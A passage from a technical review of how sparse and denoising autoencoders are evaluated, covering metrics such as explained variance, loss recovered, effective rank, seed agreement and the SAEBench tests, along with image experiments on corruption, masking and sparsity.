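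Few studies meet all of these conditions. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without masked words, using the same architecture and four L0 values from 20 to 160. But it reports one score per setting, with no spread across seeds, and all of its autoencoders have a sparsity limit.

### Reconstruction error

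The average squared error depends on the scale of the data. Explained variance removes the scale by comparing the error with that of always outputting the average input $\bar{x}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average input. It doesn't show what the reconstruction is missing. An autoencoder can lose a direction that accounts for 1% of the variance and still score 0.99, even if the network under study relies on that direction.

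A denoising autoencoder's error should be measured against the clean input for at least three kinds of test input: clean inputs, inputs with the kind and strength of corruption used in training, and inputs with unfamiliar corruption. The earlier linear example, whose two entries have variances 4 and 0.25, shows how much the choice of test input matters. The table gives the expected squared error of a network that copies its input and of the best denoisers for two noise levels.

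| Network | Clean input | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Trained at noise variance 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.04 |
| Trained at noise variance 4 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.24 |

Different networks do best under different conditions, so a study that measured only error on clean inputs would rank the useless copying network first. Good results on one unfamiliar corruption also don't guarantee good results on another. For example, a network that reconstructs inputs well under stronger Gaussian noise may still fail when pixels are missing.

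For autoencoders trained on a language model, a more relevant question is whether the model still works when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Let $H$ be the model's usual next-token loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activation. The loss recovered is

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H-H_0}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.35 with the reconstructions and 10 with the activations replaced by zeros. The loss recovered is then $6.65/7 = 0.95$, even though a rise of 0.35 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 30% less probability than before. The score is high because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much.

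An average loss can also stay the same while some predictions get better and others get worse. The KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the replacement detects these changes. Neither measure shows whether individual latents are meaningful.

### Changing one latent

Researchers test what one latent contributes by changing its value, keeping the others fixed and decoding the result. With a linear decoder, raising latent $i$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta w'_i$ to the output for every input, so the test shows only the decoder direction. With a nonlinear decoder, the change in the output depends on the other latents, so a few attractive examples may not be typical. In either case, the altered code may be one that no real input would produce.

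In a language model, researchers insert the altered activation and let the model continue its computation. The reconstruction error complicates this. Write the original activation as $h = b + Dz + e$, where $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions, $b$ is the decoder's offset and $e$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Decoding the edited code $z'$ gives $b + Dz'$, which changes the latent but also removes $e$. Adding the error back leaves only the intended change:

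$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z'-z)$$

For example, suppose $h = (3, 1)$ and its reconstruction is $(2.6, 0.8)$. A latent with direction $(1, 0)$ and value 2 contributes $(2, 0)$ to that reconstruction. Setting the latent to zero and decoding gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding back the reconstruction error, $(0.4, 0.2)$, gives $(1, 1)$, which differs from $h$ only by the latent's contribution.

Keeping the error has a drawback, because the error may contain part of the concept that the researchers want to remove. An edit with little effect could therefore mean either that the latent is unimportant or that the concept survives in $e$. This might explain an exception in SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues left the error out of one test, RAVEL, because including it lowered the scores. RAVEL edits a fact about an entity, such as the country that Paris is in, and checks that related facts, such as the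 language spoken there, stay the same.

The effect of even a clean edit does not establish how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which the edited direction had two components. One correlated with the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other affected the output but was normally dormant. The edit therefore changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using. Conversely, removing a latent that the model does use may have no effect if another pathway carries the same information. Useful controls include edits of the same size in other directions and replacement values that occur naturally.

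### Active latents and sensitivity

The active fraction $f_j$ of latent $j$ is the share of inputs on which it is active. The sum of these fractions is L0, and their average is L0 divided by the number of latents. A code can have a low L0 simply because most of its latents are never active, so Arpit and colleagues define sparsity for each latent and count dead latents separately.

The count of dead latents depends on the sample size. A latent that fires on average once per million tokens will appear dead in about 90% of 100,000-token samples, but in almost no samples of 10 million tokens. None of these counts measures whether the active latents are the right ones.

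The Jacobian of the encoder, $J_f(x)$, describes how the code responds to small changes in the input. For a ReLU encoder, its rows are the weight vectors of the active latents, with rows of zeros for the inactive ones. Its singular values measure how far the code moves per unit of input movement along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, if two latents are active, with weight vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, the singular values are 1.34 and 0.45. The code is then three times as sensitive to changes along the direction midway between the two vectors as to changes perpendicular to it. If the data lie near a $k$-dimensional manifold, a code that captures position on the manifold and is insensitive to noise should have about $k$ large singular values, with the others close to zero.

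The penalty of a contractive autoencoder is the sum of the squares of these singular values. The network can lower both the penalty and the singular values by shrinking its latents and enlarging its decoder weights, so comparisons require a fixed decoder scale. The singular values describe only the effect of very small input changes, so they don't capture the effect of noise that pushes a ReLU latent across its threshold.

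### Two-dimensional plots

Researchers often project codes or decoder directions onto a plane to see whether they form clusters. These plots can suggest hypotheses, but they cannot preserve all the distances. For example, if four inputs each activate a single, different latent at strength 1, their codes are all $\sqrt{2}$ apart. At most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another, so any plot of the four codes must place some pairs closer together than others.

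Methods for plotting latent vectors in two dimensions distort them in different ways. Principal component analysis keeps the two directions with the most variance and discards the rest, so points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the full space. If 100 directions had equal variance, the plot would show 2% of the total. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep close neighbours together, but the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them are unreliable, and the plot can change with the random seed or the settings. Claims about distances or clusters therefore need measurements on the full vectors.

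### Spread and duplication in the dictionary

The cosine similarity between two decoder directions,

$$\cos(w'_i, w'_j) = \frac{w'_i\cdot w'_j}{\|w'_i\|\,\|w'_j\|},$$

is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they are opposite. A common summary takes each latent's highest cosine with any other latent and averages the results. High values can reveal duplicates, but they can also mean that the network stores related features in similar directions. Cosine similarity ignores the encoder as well, so it cannot distinguish a real duplicate from a latent that writes the same direction but responds to different inputs.

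Effective rank measures how evenly a dictionary spreads over the available dimensions. *OpticalRec* (2026) gives the definition by Roy and Vetterli, from 2007. First divide each singular value $\sigma_i$ of the decoder matrix by their sum, then take the exponential of the entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

The result is 1 if all directions lie on one line, and equals the number of dimensions if the dictionary covers them all equally.

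Three small dictionaries in two dimensions show what effective rank does not measure. The first has three unit directions 120 degrees apart, like red, green and blue in the earlier example. Both singular values are $\sqrt{1.5}$, so $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and the effective rank is exactly 2. The second has two identical directions and one perpendicular to them. Its singular values are $\sqrt{2}$ and 1, so $p = (0.586, 0.414)$, the entropy is 0.678 and the effective rank is 1.97. The third has two perpendicular directions, each appearing twice.

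| Dictionary | Effective rank | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Three directions 120 degrees apart | 2.00 | −0.5 |
| Two identical directions and a perpendicular one | 1.97 | 1 |
| Two perpendicular directions, each twice | 2.00 | 1 |

Effective rank barely detects the duplicate in the second dictionary and misses both duplicates in the third, where half of the latents are redundant. It also can't exceed the number of input dimensions. A dictionary with 4,096 latents for 512-dimensional activations has an effective rank of at most 512, so effective rank can't be used to count the features in superposition.

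Variants of effective rank give different numbers. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that effective rank can also be computed from the squared singular values, which lowers the result for the second dictionary to 1.89. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares effective rank with the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is never larger than effective rank for the same $p$. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies the formula to a matrix of how strongly pairs of latents are active together, so it measures variety in the codes rather than in the dictionary. Studies should therefore state which matrix and formula they used.

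Pan, Wang and Lei, in *Beyond Sparsity*, use effective rank alongside two other measures of diversity. Feature coverage compares the dictionary with a reference collection of $M$ directions $u_i$, called a feature bank. It is the fraction of these directions that have a close match:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos(u_i, w'_j) > \tau\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score depends on the threshold $\tau$ and on the bank. If the bank comes from other autoencoders, high coverage shows agreement with them, but not necessarily that the features are ones the language model uses. Duplicates don't lower the score.

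Semantic volume measures the variety of the latents' descriptions. A language model writes an explanation of each latent, and a text-embedding model turns the explanations into vectors, the columns of a matrix $V$. The volume is

$$\log\det(V^\top V + \epsilon I)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, two unit vectors at right angles give 0.02, while two identical ones give $-3.91$. Semantic volume therefore reacts to duplicates much more strongly than effective rank does, but the size of the reaction depends on $\epsilon$.

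Semantic volume also depends on the explanations and the embedding model. A vague explanation can make two different latents look alike, and some embedding models place everything close together. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average cosine between the embeddings of different images was 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3. CLIP also consistently gave higher scores on a measure that counts a latent as monosemantic if the images that activate it have similar embeddings. A text-embedding model with the same bias would lower semantic volume, so only values from the same embedding model are comparable.

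### Agreement between random seeds

If a dictionary reflects the structure of the network under study, autoencoders with different random seeds should learn similar directions. The latents have no fixed order, so researchers first pair them up. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, and the average similarity of the pairs is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos\big(w'^{A}_k,\, w'^{B}_{\pi(k)}\big)$$

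*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, treats an average of about 0.35 as low.

Many studies report the fraction of latents that two autoencoders share, because an average similarity can hide a mixture of perfect matches and complete failures. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the latents twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a strict count, in which a latent is shared only if both pairings agree and both cosines exceed 0.7. It also reports a looser count that lets several latents share one partner, which can hide duplicates.

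Two autoencoders can find the same information even when their individual latents agree poorly. Suppose each has two perpendicular directions in the same plane, but one pair is rotated by 45 degrees. The average cosine between matched directions is 0.71, although the two dictionaries span the same space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern in trained autoencoders, where the subspaces spanned by unstable latents recur across seeds even though the individual latents rarely do.

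Even when two autoencoders agree closely, they can make the same mistake, and features with similar directions can affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effect on the network's output.

### Recovery of known features

With synthetic data, researchers know the true feature directions $d_i$ and can check the dictionary directly. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs latents with features in the same way as above and averages the absolute cosines:

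$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m,n)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w'_j\cdot d_i|$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents, $n$ is the number of features, and all directions have length 1. Despite its name, the MCC is an average of cosines and doesn't measure when the latents fire.

The small dictionaries above show how much the MCC can overstate feature recovery. If the true features are red, green and blue at 120 degrees, and the learned dictionary contains the red direction twice and one direction perpendicular to it, the best pairing has absolute cosines of 1, 0.5 and 0.87. The MCC is then 0.79, even though the autoencoder found only one of the three features. Chance matches are this good only in very few dimensions. The MCC also ignores unpaired features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard test, there are 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, so an autoencoder could score a perfect 1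 and still miss three quarters of the features.

F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that occur when its feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If a feature is present in 100 inputs and its latent fires on 80 inputs, 60 of which contain the feature, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. F1 ignores how strongly the latent fires, so it doesn't detect shrinkage. Several latents can also have a high F1 for the same feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore add a uniqueness score, which is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents.

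High scores on synthetic data show that a method works when the data are sums of sparse feature directions, but not that a language model's activations have this structure.

### The SAEBench tests

There is no list of a language model's true features, so SAEBench tests autoencoders on concepts that people have labelled, such as professions and languages. Its eight tests include loss recovered, RAVEL, and one that checks whether suppressing selected latents removes dangerous biological knowledge from the model. The other five appear throughout the literature.

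In automated interpretability tests, a language model reads texts that activate a latent, describes the latent, and then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts will activate it. Ten of the 14 are random texts, so always predicting "inactive" would usually be about 71% accurate. The test also scores each latent separately, so redundant latents can all receive high scores, as Pan and colleagues point out.

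**Sparse probing** measures how well a few latents detect a concept. For each concept, the test averages the code over each text, picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on them. It then measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts. High accuracy with $k=1$ means a single latent detects the concept well. The test covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, including professions, programming languages and news topics. It can't show whether the language model uses the latent.

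**Absorption.** This test asks whether other latents have taken over part of a general feature, here the first letter of a word. A latent for "starts with S" may stay silent on a particular S-word because a more specific latent already supplies the "starts with S" direction. The test works in three steps:

1. For each letter, train a classifier on the language model's activations and take its direction $q$ as the direction of the feature.
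2. Use sparse probing to find the main latent for the letter, and add further latents if each one clearly improves detection.
3. On words that the classifier gets right, compare how much the main latents and the other latents contribute along $q$.

Let $M$ be the main latents' contribution and $A$ that of the other latents that point partly along $q$. If $M$ is less than the activation's own component along $q$, the score for that word is $A/(A+M)$, so $M=1$ and $A=3$ give 0.75. Otherwise the score is 0. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that this fraction also detects partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires, but more weakly. Many papers report one minus the absorption score, so higher is better. With the default settings, any other latent with a positive component along $q$ counts, so accidental overlaps can raise the score. The test covers only spelling, so a good result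 doesn't rule out absorption in other features.

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but on biased data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier partly learns gender. The test then sets the $n$ latents most closely tied to gender to zero and measures accuracy on balanced data:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

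$A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is $15/35 = 0.43$. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a score of 1 means full recovery of the accuracy lost to the bias.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** needs no biased data, unlike spurious correlation removal (SCR). It trains a classifier for each of several classes, sets the $n$ latents most relevant to one class to zero, and compares how much accuracy each classifier loses. If the nurse classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 3 on average, the score is the difference, 0.17. Both tests add the reconstruction error back after the edit, and both scores depend on $n$, which ranges up to 500.

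Chanin checked how well these tests detect deliberately broken autoencoders. One was a trained autoencoder with its decoder directions shuffled, so that every latent was paired with the wrong direction. Another had random weights but the same L0 as the trained autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Sparse probing, $k=5$ | Automated interpretability | SCR, $n=10$ | TPP, $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
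| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so they can't detect a broken decoder. Their scores also need to be compared with scores from random weights, because a score of 0.744 might otherwise look good.

SCR and TPP detect both failures but are poor at ranking autoencoders that work. Scores for the same autoencoder varied so much between random seeds that two single-run TPP scores at $n=50$ would have to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable, when the average score was only 0.094. At $n=500$, both scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer. On synthetic data at $n=10$, TPP was unrelated to the MCC. SCR correlated with the MCC but ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones.

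Chanin recommends against using either test. The correlations come mainly from one kind of synthetic data, and the SCR correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when the data changed, so their exact values mean little. But the repeated runs used real language models and are enough reason to discount small differences in SCR or TPP between training methods. Sparse probing was more dependable, especially in a version with 113 datasets, but even that version did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design. The audit did not cover absorption.

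## Image experiments on corruption and sparsity

Autoencoders trained on images are easy to inspect because each latent has one encoder weight per pixel. Researchers can display these weights as a small picture, called a filter, which shows the pattern that activates the latent most strongly. The early evidence about corruption and sparsity consists largely of these pictures and the accuracy of classifiers that take the code as input.

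### Filters learned from photographs and digits

In 2010, Vincent and colleagues trained autoencoders with sigmoid latents on 12-by-12-pixel patches of nature photographs. The learned filters depended strongly on the training method.

| Training | Latents | Typical filters |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 50 | Small blobs |
| No corruption | 200 | No recognisable structure |
| Weight decay | 200 | Some small blobs |
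| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.5$ | 200 | Short, oriented edges |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 10% of pixels | 100 | Oriented edges, slightly more spread out |
| Masking, 55% of pixels | 100 | Edges and gratings (parallel stripes) |

In a linear autoencoder, noise acts much like weight decay, so the edge-like filters might have appeared because noise keeps the weights small. Vincent and colleagues tested this by replacing noise with weight decay at ten strengths, from 0.0001 to 1, and none produced edge-like filters. A uniform penalty on squared weights therefore can't replace noise in this nonlinear network. Other penalties might, and Olshausen and Field had already obtained edge-like filters with a sparseness cost.

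Preventing the network from copying its input doesn't fully explain the edge filters either. A patch has 144 pixels, so a network with 50 latents has too few to copy it. That network learned blobs when trained without noise, but with salt-and-pepper or masking noise it learned much the same filters as networks with 100 or 200 latents.

Vincent and colleagues trained several autoencoders on MNIST digits from the same random starting weights, changing only the fraction of masked pixels. Without masking, most filters looked random and a few responded to small blobs of ink. With 25% or 50% of pixels masked, many more filters had a clear structure, and the structures were larger, including pen strokes and parts of digits such as loops. As the corruption increased, a latent's filter often kept its position and orientation but grew from a blob into a stroke. To repair a heavily masked digit, the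 network has to combine evidence from a larger area.

### The 2010 classification benchmark

Vincent and colleagues then tested whether denoising helped a classifier. They trained a stack of three denoising autoencoders without labels, added an output layer, and used labels to adjust, or fine-tune, the whole network. They compared it with a stack of ordinary autoencoders, a deep belief network (a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines) and a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier with no deep layers. The table gives test errors in per cent. The last column gives the fraction of inputs masked, except for music, where it gives the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise.

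| Problem | SVM | Ordinary autoencoders | Deep belief network | Denoising autoencoders | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 25% |
| MNIST, fewer training images | 3.03 | 3.46 | 3.11 | 2.84 | 10% |
| Rotated digits | 11.11 | 10.30 | 10.30 | 9.53 | 25% |
| Digits on random pixels | 14.58 | 11.28 | 6.73 | 10.30 | 40% |
| Digits on photographs | 22.61 | 23.00 | 16.31 | 16.68 | 25% |
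| Rotated digits on photographs | 55.18 | 51.93 | 47.39 | 43.76 | 25% |
| Tall or wide rectangles | 2.15 | 2.41 | 2.60 | 1.99 | 10% |
| Rectangles on photographs | 24.04 | 24.05 | 22.50 | 21.59 | 25% |
| Convex or non-convex shapes | 19.13 | 18.41 | 18.63 | 19.06 | 10% |
| Music genres | 14.41 | 16.15 | 18.38 | 16.02 | 0.05 |

Denoising autoencoders beat ordinary ones on nine of the ten problems, and on seven of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. On the other three, MNIST, convex shapes and music, the results were too close to show which method was better.

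In 2010, such pretraining was attractive mainly because it made deep networks trainable at all. On rotated digits with photographic backgrounds, a network with three hidden layers and random starting weights had an error above 89%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Deep networks now train well from random weights, so the benchmark is useful mainly as evidence about the effects of corruption.

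Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the table doesn't measure the original code. Vincent and colleagues also trained SVMs directly on codes learned without labels. On rotated digits, a linear SVM's error fell from 43.5% with raw pixels to 10.0% with the third layer's code. On the hardest problem, a nonlinear SVM had an error of 39.1%, compared with 43.8% for the fine-tuned network. Codes from a network with random weights got worse with each layer, so the improvement came from training.

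Another control trained SVMs and ordinary autoencoders on images with masking noise, without requiring them to restore the clean images. On three problems, the added noise sometimes reduced the error slightly and sometimes increased it, while denoising gave significantly lower errors over a wide range of noise levels. The clean target therefore seems to matter, although the comparison is imperfect because the denoising stack also corrupted the input of every higher layer.

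Gaussian noise gave a lower error than masking on rotated digits (8.9% against 9.5%) but a higher error on digits with random backgrounds (11.7% against 10.3%). Salt-and-pepper noise had the lowest errors on all three problems tested when the loss gave extra weight to the corrupted pixels.

### Noise at the input, before the activation function and in the code

Poole and colleagues extended denoising autoencoders by adding noise at two later points, just before the activation function and in the code itself. With a linear decoder and squared error, each adds a different term to the expected loss:

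- Input noise adds approximately $\sigma^2\|J_r(x)\|_F^2$, the penalty on the sensitivity of the whole reconstruction.
- Independent noise before the activation function adds approximately $\sigma^2\sum_i s'(a_i)^2\|w'_i\|^2$.
- Independent noise of fixed variance in the code adds exactly $\sigma^2\sum_i\|w'_i\|^2$.
- Dropout in the code, which sets randomly chosen latents to zero, adds a term proportional to $\sum_i z_i^2\|w'_i\|^2$.

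Where noise is added determines how the network can limit its effect on the output. Input noise passes through the encoder, so the encoder can learn weights that cancel some of it. Noise added just before the activation function bypasses the encoder weights, but a sigmoid latent can still suppress it by staying on a flat part of the curve, where $s'(a_i)$ is near zero. If the encoder and decoder share weights, the penalty this noise produces is that of a contractive autoencoder. Noise added to the code enters after the activation function, so neither the encoder weights nor the flat parts of the sigmoid can reduce it.

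The type of noise added to the code also matters. Fixed-variance noise amounts to weight decay on the decoder, and the network can weaken this penalty by enlarging its latents and shrinking the decoder weights. Such rescaling does not reduce the dropout penalty, which depends on $z_i\|w'_i\|$, the size of the latent's contribution to the output. The network can reduce the dropout penalty by splitting a contribution among several latents. One latent that contributes 1 has a penalty of 1, while two that contribute 0.5 each in the same direction have penalties of 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total. Dropout therefore favours redundancy, whereas noise with a variance equal to the latent's value gives the L1 penalty described earlier.

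Poole and colleagues tested these ideas on MNIST with 2,000 latents. The table shows the number of errors on 10,000 test digits after two kinds of fine-tuning.

| Pretraining | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 164 | 143 |
| Contractive penalty | 149 | 109 |
| Input noise | 145 | 128 |
| Input noise and Gaussian noise in the code | 159 | 135 |
| Input noise and value-dependent noise in the code | 143 | 122 |
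| Input noise and dropout in the code | 138 | 99 |

Adding fixed-variance Gaussian noise to the code removed most of the benefit of input noise. Poole and colleagues attributed the code noise's weak effect to its equivalence to weight decay. Error counts of this size vary by about 12 by chance, so the differences between 138, 143, 145 and 149 could be due to chance. There is no separate count for noise added before the activation function, so only the formula supports treating that location differently.

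Dropout in the code also improved denoising, reducing the average error on natural image patches from 3.2 to 2.5. On digits, more noise in the code produced filters that covered larger strokes and segments, and a smaller network classified best with noise in both the input and the code. The size of the benefit on CIFAR-10 is unclear because the paper's text gives accuracies of 73.6% without dropout and 74.5% with it, but a table gives 71.1% and 74.6%.

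In a network trained only to classify digits, the order of the noise types changed. The network made 85 errors with Gaussian noise in its hidden layers, 110 with dropout and 154 with no noise. All the noise types, including dropout, made the activations sparser and less correlated, even though dropout's penalty in an autoencoder favours redundancy. The effect of a type of noise therefore also depends on the task.

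### Sparsity penalties, alone and combined with corruption

Jiang, Rong and colleagues (2015), in *An empirical analysis of different sparse penalties for autoencoder*, compared four penalties on five image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used L1, the KL penalty on average activity, an L2 penalty based on squared latent values, and a Student-t penalty, usually written $\sum_i\log(1+z_i^2)$. All four produced sparser codes and better classification than an unpenalised autoencoder.

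The success of L2 is surprising because it does not favour codes concentrated in a few latents. The L1 and Student-t penalties are both lower for the code $(1,0)$ than for $(0.71,0.71)$, with Student-t values of 0.69 and 0.81, but the L2 penalty, the sum of squares, is 1 for both. Part of the benefit may therefore come from discouraging activity in general. The results are stronger evidence for penalising the code than for using any particular penalty.

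In *Research on denoising sparse autoencoder*, Meng, Ding and Xue (2016) combined corruption and a sparsity constraint in one model. They reported that it learned interesting features and reconstructed the data well. Either method could have been responsible for this result, so separating their contributions would require the four-way comparison described earlier.

A follow-up, *Research of stacked denoising sparse autoencoder* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2018), varied the corruption and the sparsity constraint. The combined model classified more accurately than the other stacked models on every dataset and at every depth, but strengthening the sparsity constraint was "to some extent equal" to increasing the corruption. If the two methods partly replace each other, the benefit of adding noise depends on how strong the sparsity constraint already is.

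### Sparse image features under noise and distribution shift

More recent work has applied sparse autoencoders to trained image networks. In *Beyond Interpretability* (ICLR 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether monosemantic features make classifiers more robust. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 image network trained without labels by contrastive learning, which gives similar representations to two altered versions of the same image and different ones to different images. They compared the baseline's features with the code of a TopK sparse autoencoder trained on those features, and with those of a network trained by a variant of contrastive learning that allows only non-negative features.

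For each version they kept the encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output, a test called a linear probe. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Condition | Baseline | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels and images | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 10% wrong training labels | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
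| 60% wrong training labels | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 90% wrong training labels | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Gaussian noise on test images, $\sigma=0.6$ | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Uniform noise on test images, strength 0.6 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Stylised images | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Corrupted photographs | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

The sparse autoencoder loses 0.7 percentage points on clean data and gains 11.2 when 90% of the labels are wrong. A classifier can still learn from these labels because, within each class, the correct label appears 10% of the time and each of the 99 wrong labels appears about 0.9% of the time. The autoencoder gains at most 1.8 points under input noise or distribution shift.

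On CIFAR-100, the baseline reached 54.6% accuracy with clean labels. With 90% wrong labels, the sparse autoencoder improved on the baseline by only 2.6 points and non-negative training by 9.6, though non-negative training lost 1.8 points on clean labels. Oddly, non-negative training was more accurate with 10% wrong labels (54.2%) than with none (52.8%), so differences of one or two points in these experiments deserve caution.

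It is less certain whether monosemanticity caused the gains. To measure monosemanticity, Zhang and colleagues took the images that activate each feature and calculated the share belonging to the most common class. This share averaged 1.0% for the baseline, 7.2% for the sparse autoencoder and 12.3% for non-negative training. With 100 equal classes, a feature active on every image would score 1%, so the measure partly reflects sparsity. Even in the sparse autoencoder, most of the images that activate a typical feature come from outside its most common class.

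Another test used a toy model that compresses 40 features into 20 dimensions. With clean data, a code with superposition was more accurate than one that stored only 20 features separately (58% against 50%), because it retained information about more features. When 90% of the labels were wrong, the code with superposition was less accurate (26% against 31%). This shows that superposition can make a classifier more sensitive to noise, but not that it explains the result for photographs.

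Methods without a sparsity penalty can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, took features from a diffusion model at five noise levels, trained a classifier on each and averaged their predictions. When 80% of the labels were wrong, accuracy on a set of ImageNet classes rose from 47.3% to 56.3%.

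### Masked images in current encoders

The modern models most similar to those in the 2010 masking experiments are masked autoencoders, which hide whole patches of an image and predict the missing pixels. JEPA, a newer family, instead predicts a representation of the hidden patches produced by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. In *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained both kinds of model on ImageNet-100, varying the shape of the mask but not the number of hidden patches. The table shows linear-probe accuracy.

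| Mask | Predicting pixels | Predicting a representation |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal strips, one patch tall | 52.9% | 40.3% |
| Random patches | 55.1% | 40.8% |
| Twelve small blocks | 59.2% | 49.1% |
| Four blocks | 59.8% | 64.3% |
| One large block | 58.3% | 62.9% |

Simple interpolation from nearby pixels can fill in scattered patches and thin strips, but not the middle of a large block. The shape of the hidden area therefore matters as well as its size, which refines the finding from digits that heavier corruption leads to larger filters. Vincent and colleagues had avoided corruption that uses the two-dimensional layout of images so that their method would work on any kind of input. That choice sacrifices relatively little accuracy when the network predicts pixels, where accuracy varied by 6.8 points across eight mask shapes, but far more when it predicts its own representation, where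 the range was 25.1 points.

The difference arises because a network that supplies its own targets can make them easy to predict. When Xie and Alanwar took the targets from a fixed, already trained network instead, the gap between random patches and blocks shrank from 19 points to 1.5.

The best amount of masking is still intermediate, and it may not be the amount that produces the best-looking reconstructions. In *ICHOR* (2026), a study of brain blood-flow scans, reconstructions looked sharper as the fraction masked in training rose from 25% to 75%. But 50% masking gave the best results for a classifier that separated cognitively impaired patients with signs of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, from healthy people without them. The classifier's area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, was 76.7% with 25% masking, 78.9% with 50% and 71.9% with 75%.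 *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (2025) found that the best fraction depends on the task and model size, and that drawing the fraction at random during training can beat the best fixed value.

Denoising autoencoders have always drawn a new mask each time an image is used in training. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) reports that this improved later classification compared with giving each image a fixed mask. Much of this advantage disappeared when training also included random cropping and flipping, which vary the task in a similar way. The paper also proves that, when some inputs are noisier than others, a linear masked autoencoder can recover a hidden direction that principal component analysis misses. An intuitive reason is that independent noise in one pixel adds to that pixel's variance but does not help predict other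 pixels.

### Diffusion models as denoising autoencoders

*Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (2023) describes a diffusion model as a denoising autoencoder trained at many noise levels, with the level given as an input. The performance of linear probes on its internal features peaks at an intermediate noise level. According to Li and colleagues, adding noise first removes details that are irrelevant to the class, but too much noise makes the classes hard to tell apart. The peak remains when the model receives clean images and only the noise setting changes, so image corruption does not fully explain it. With too few training images, the model memorises them and the peak disappears. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) uses the stability of the features to predict the best noise level without labels.

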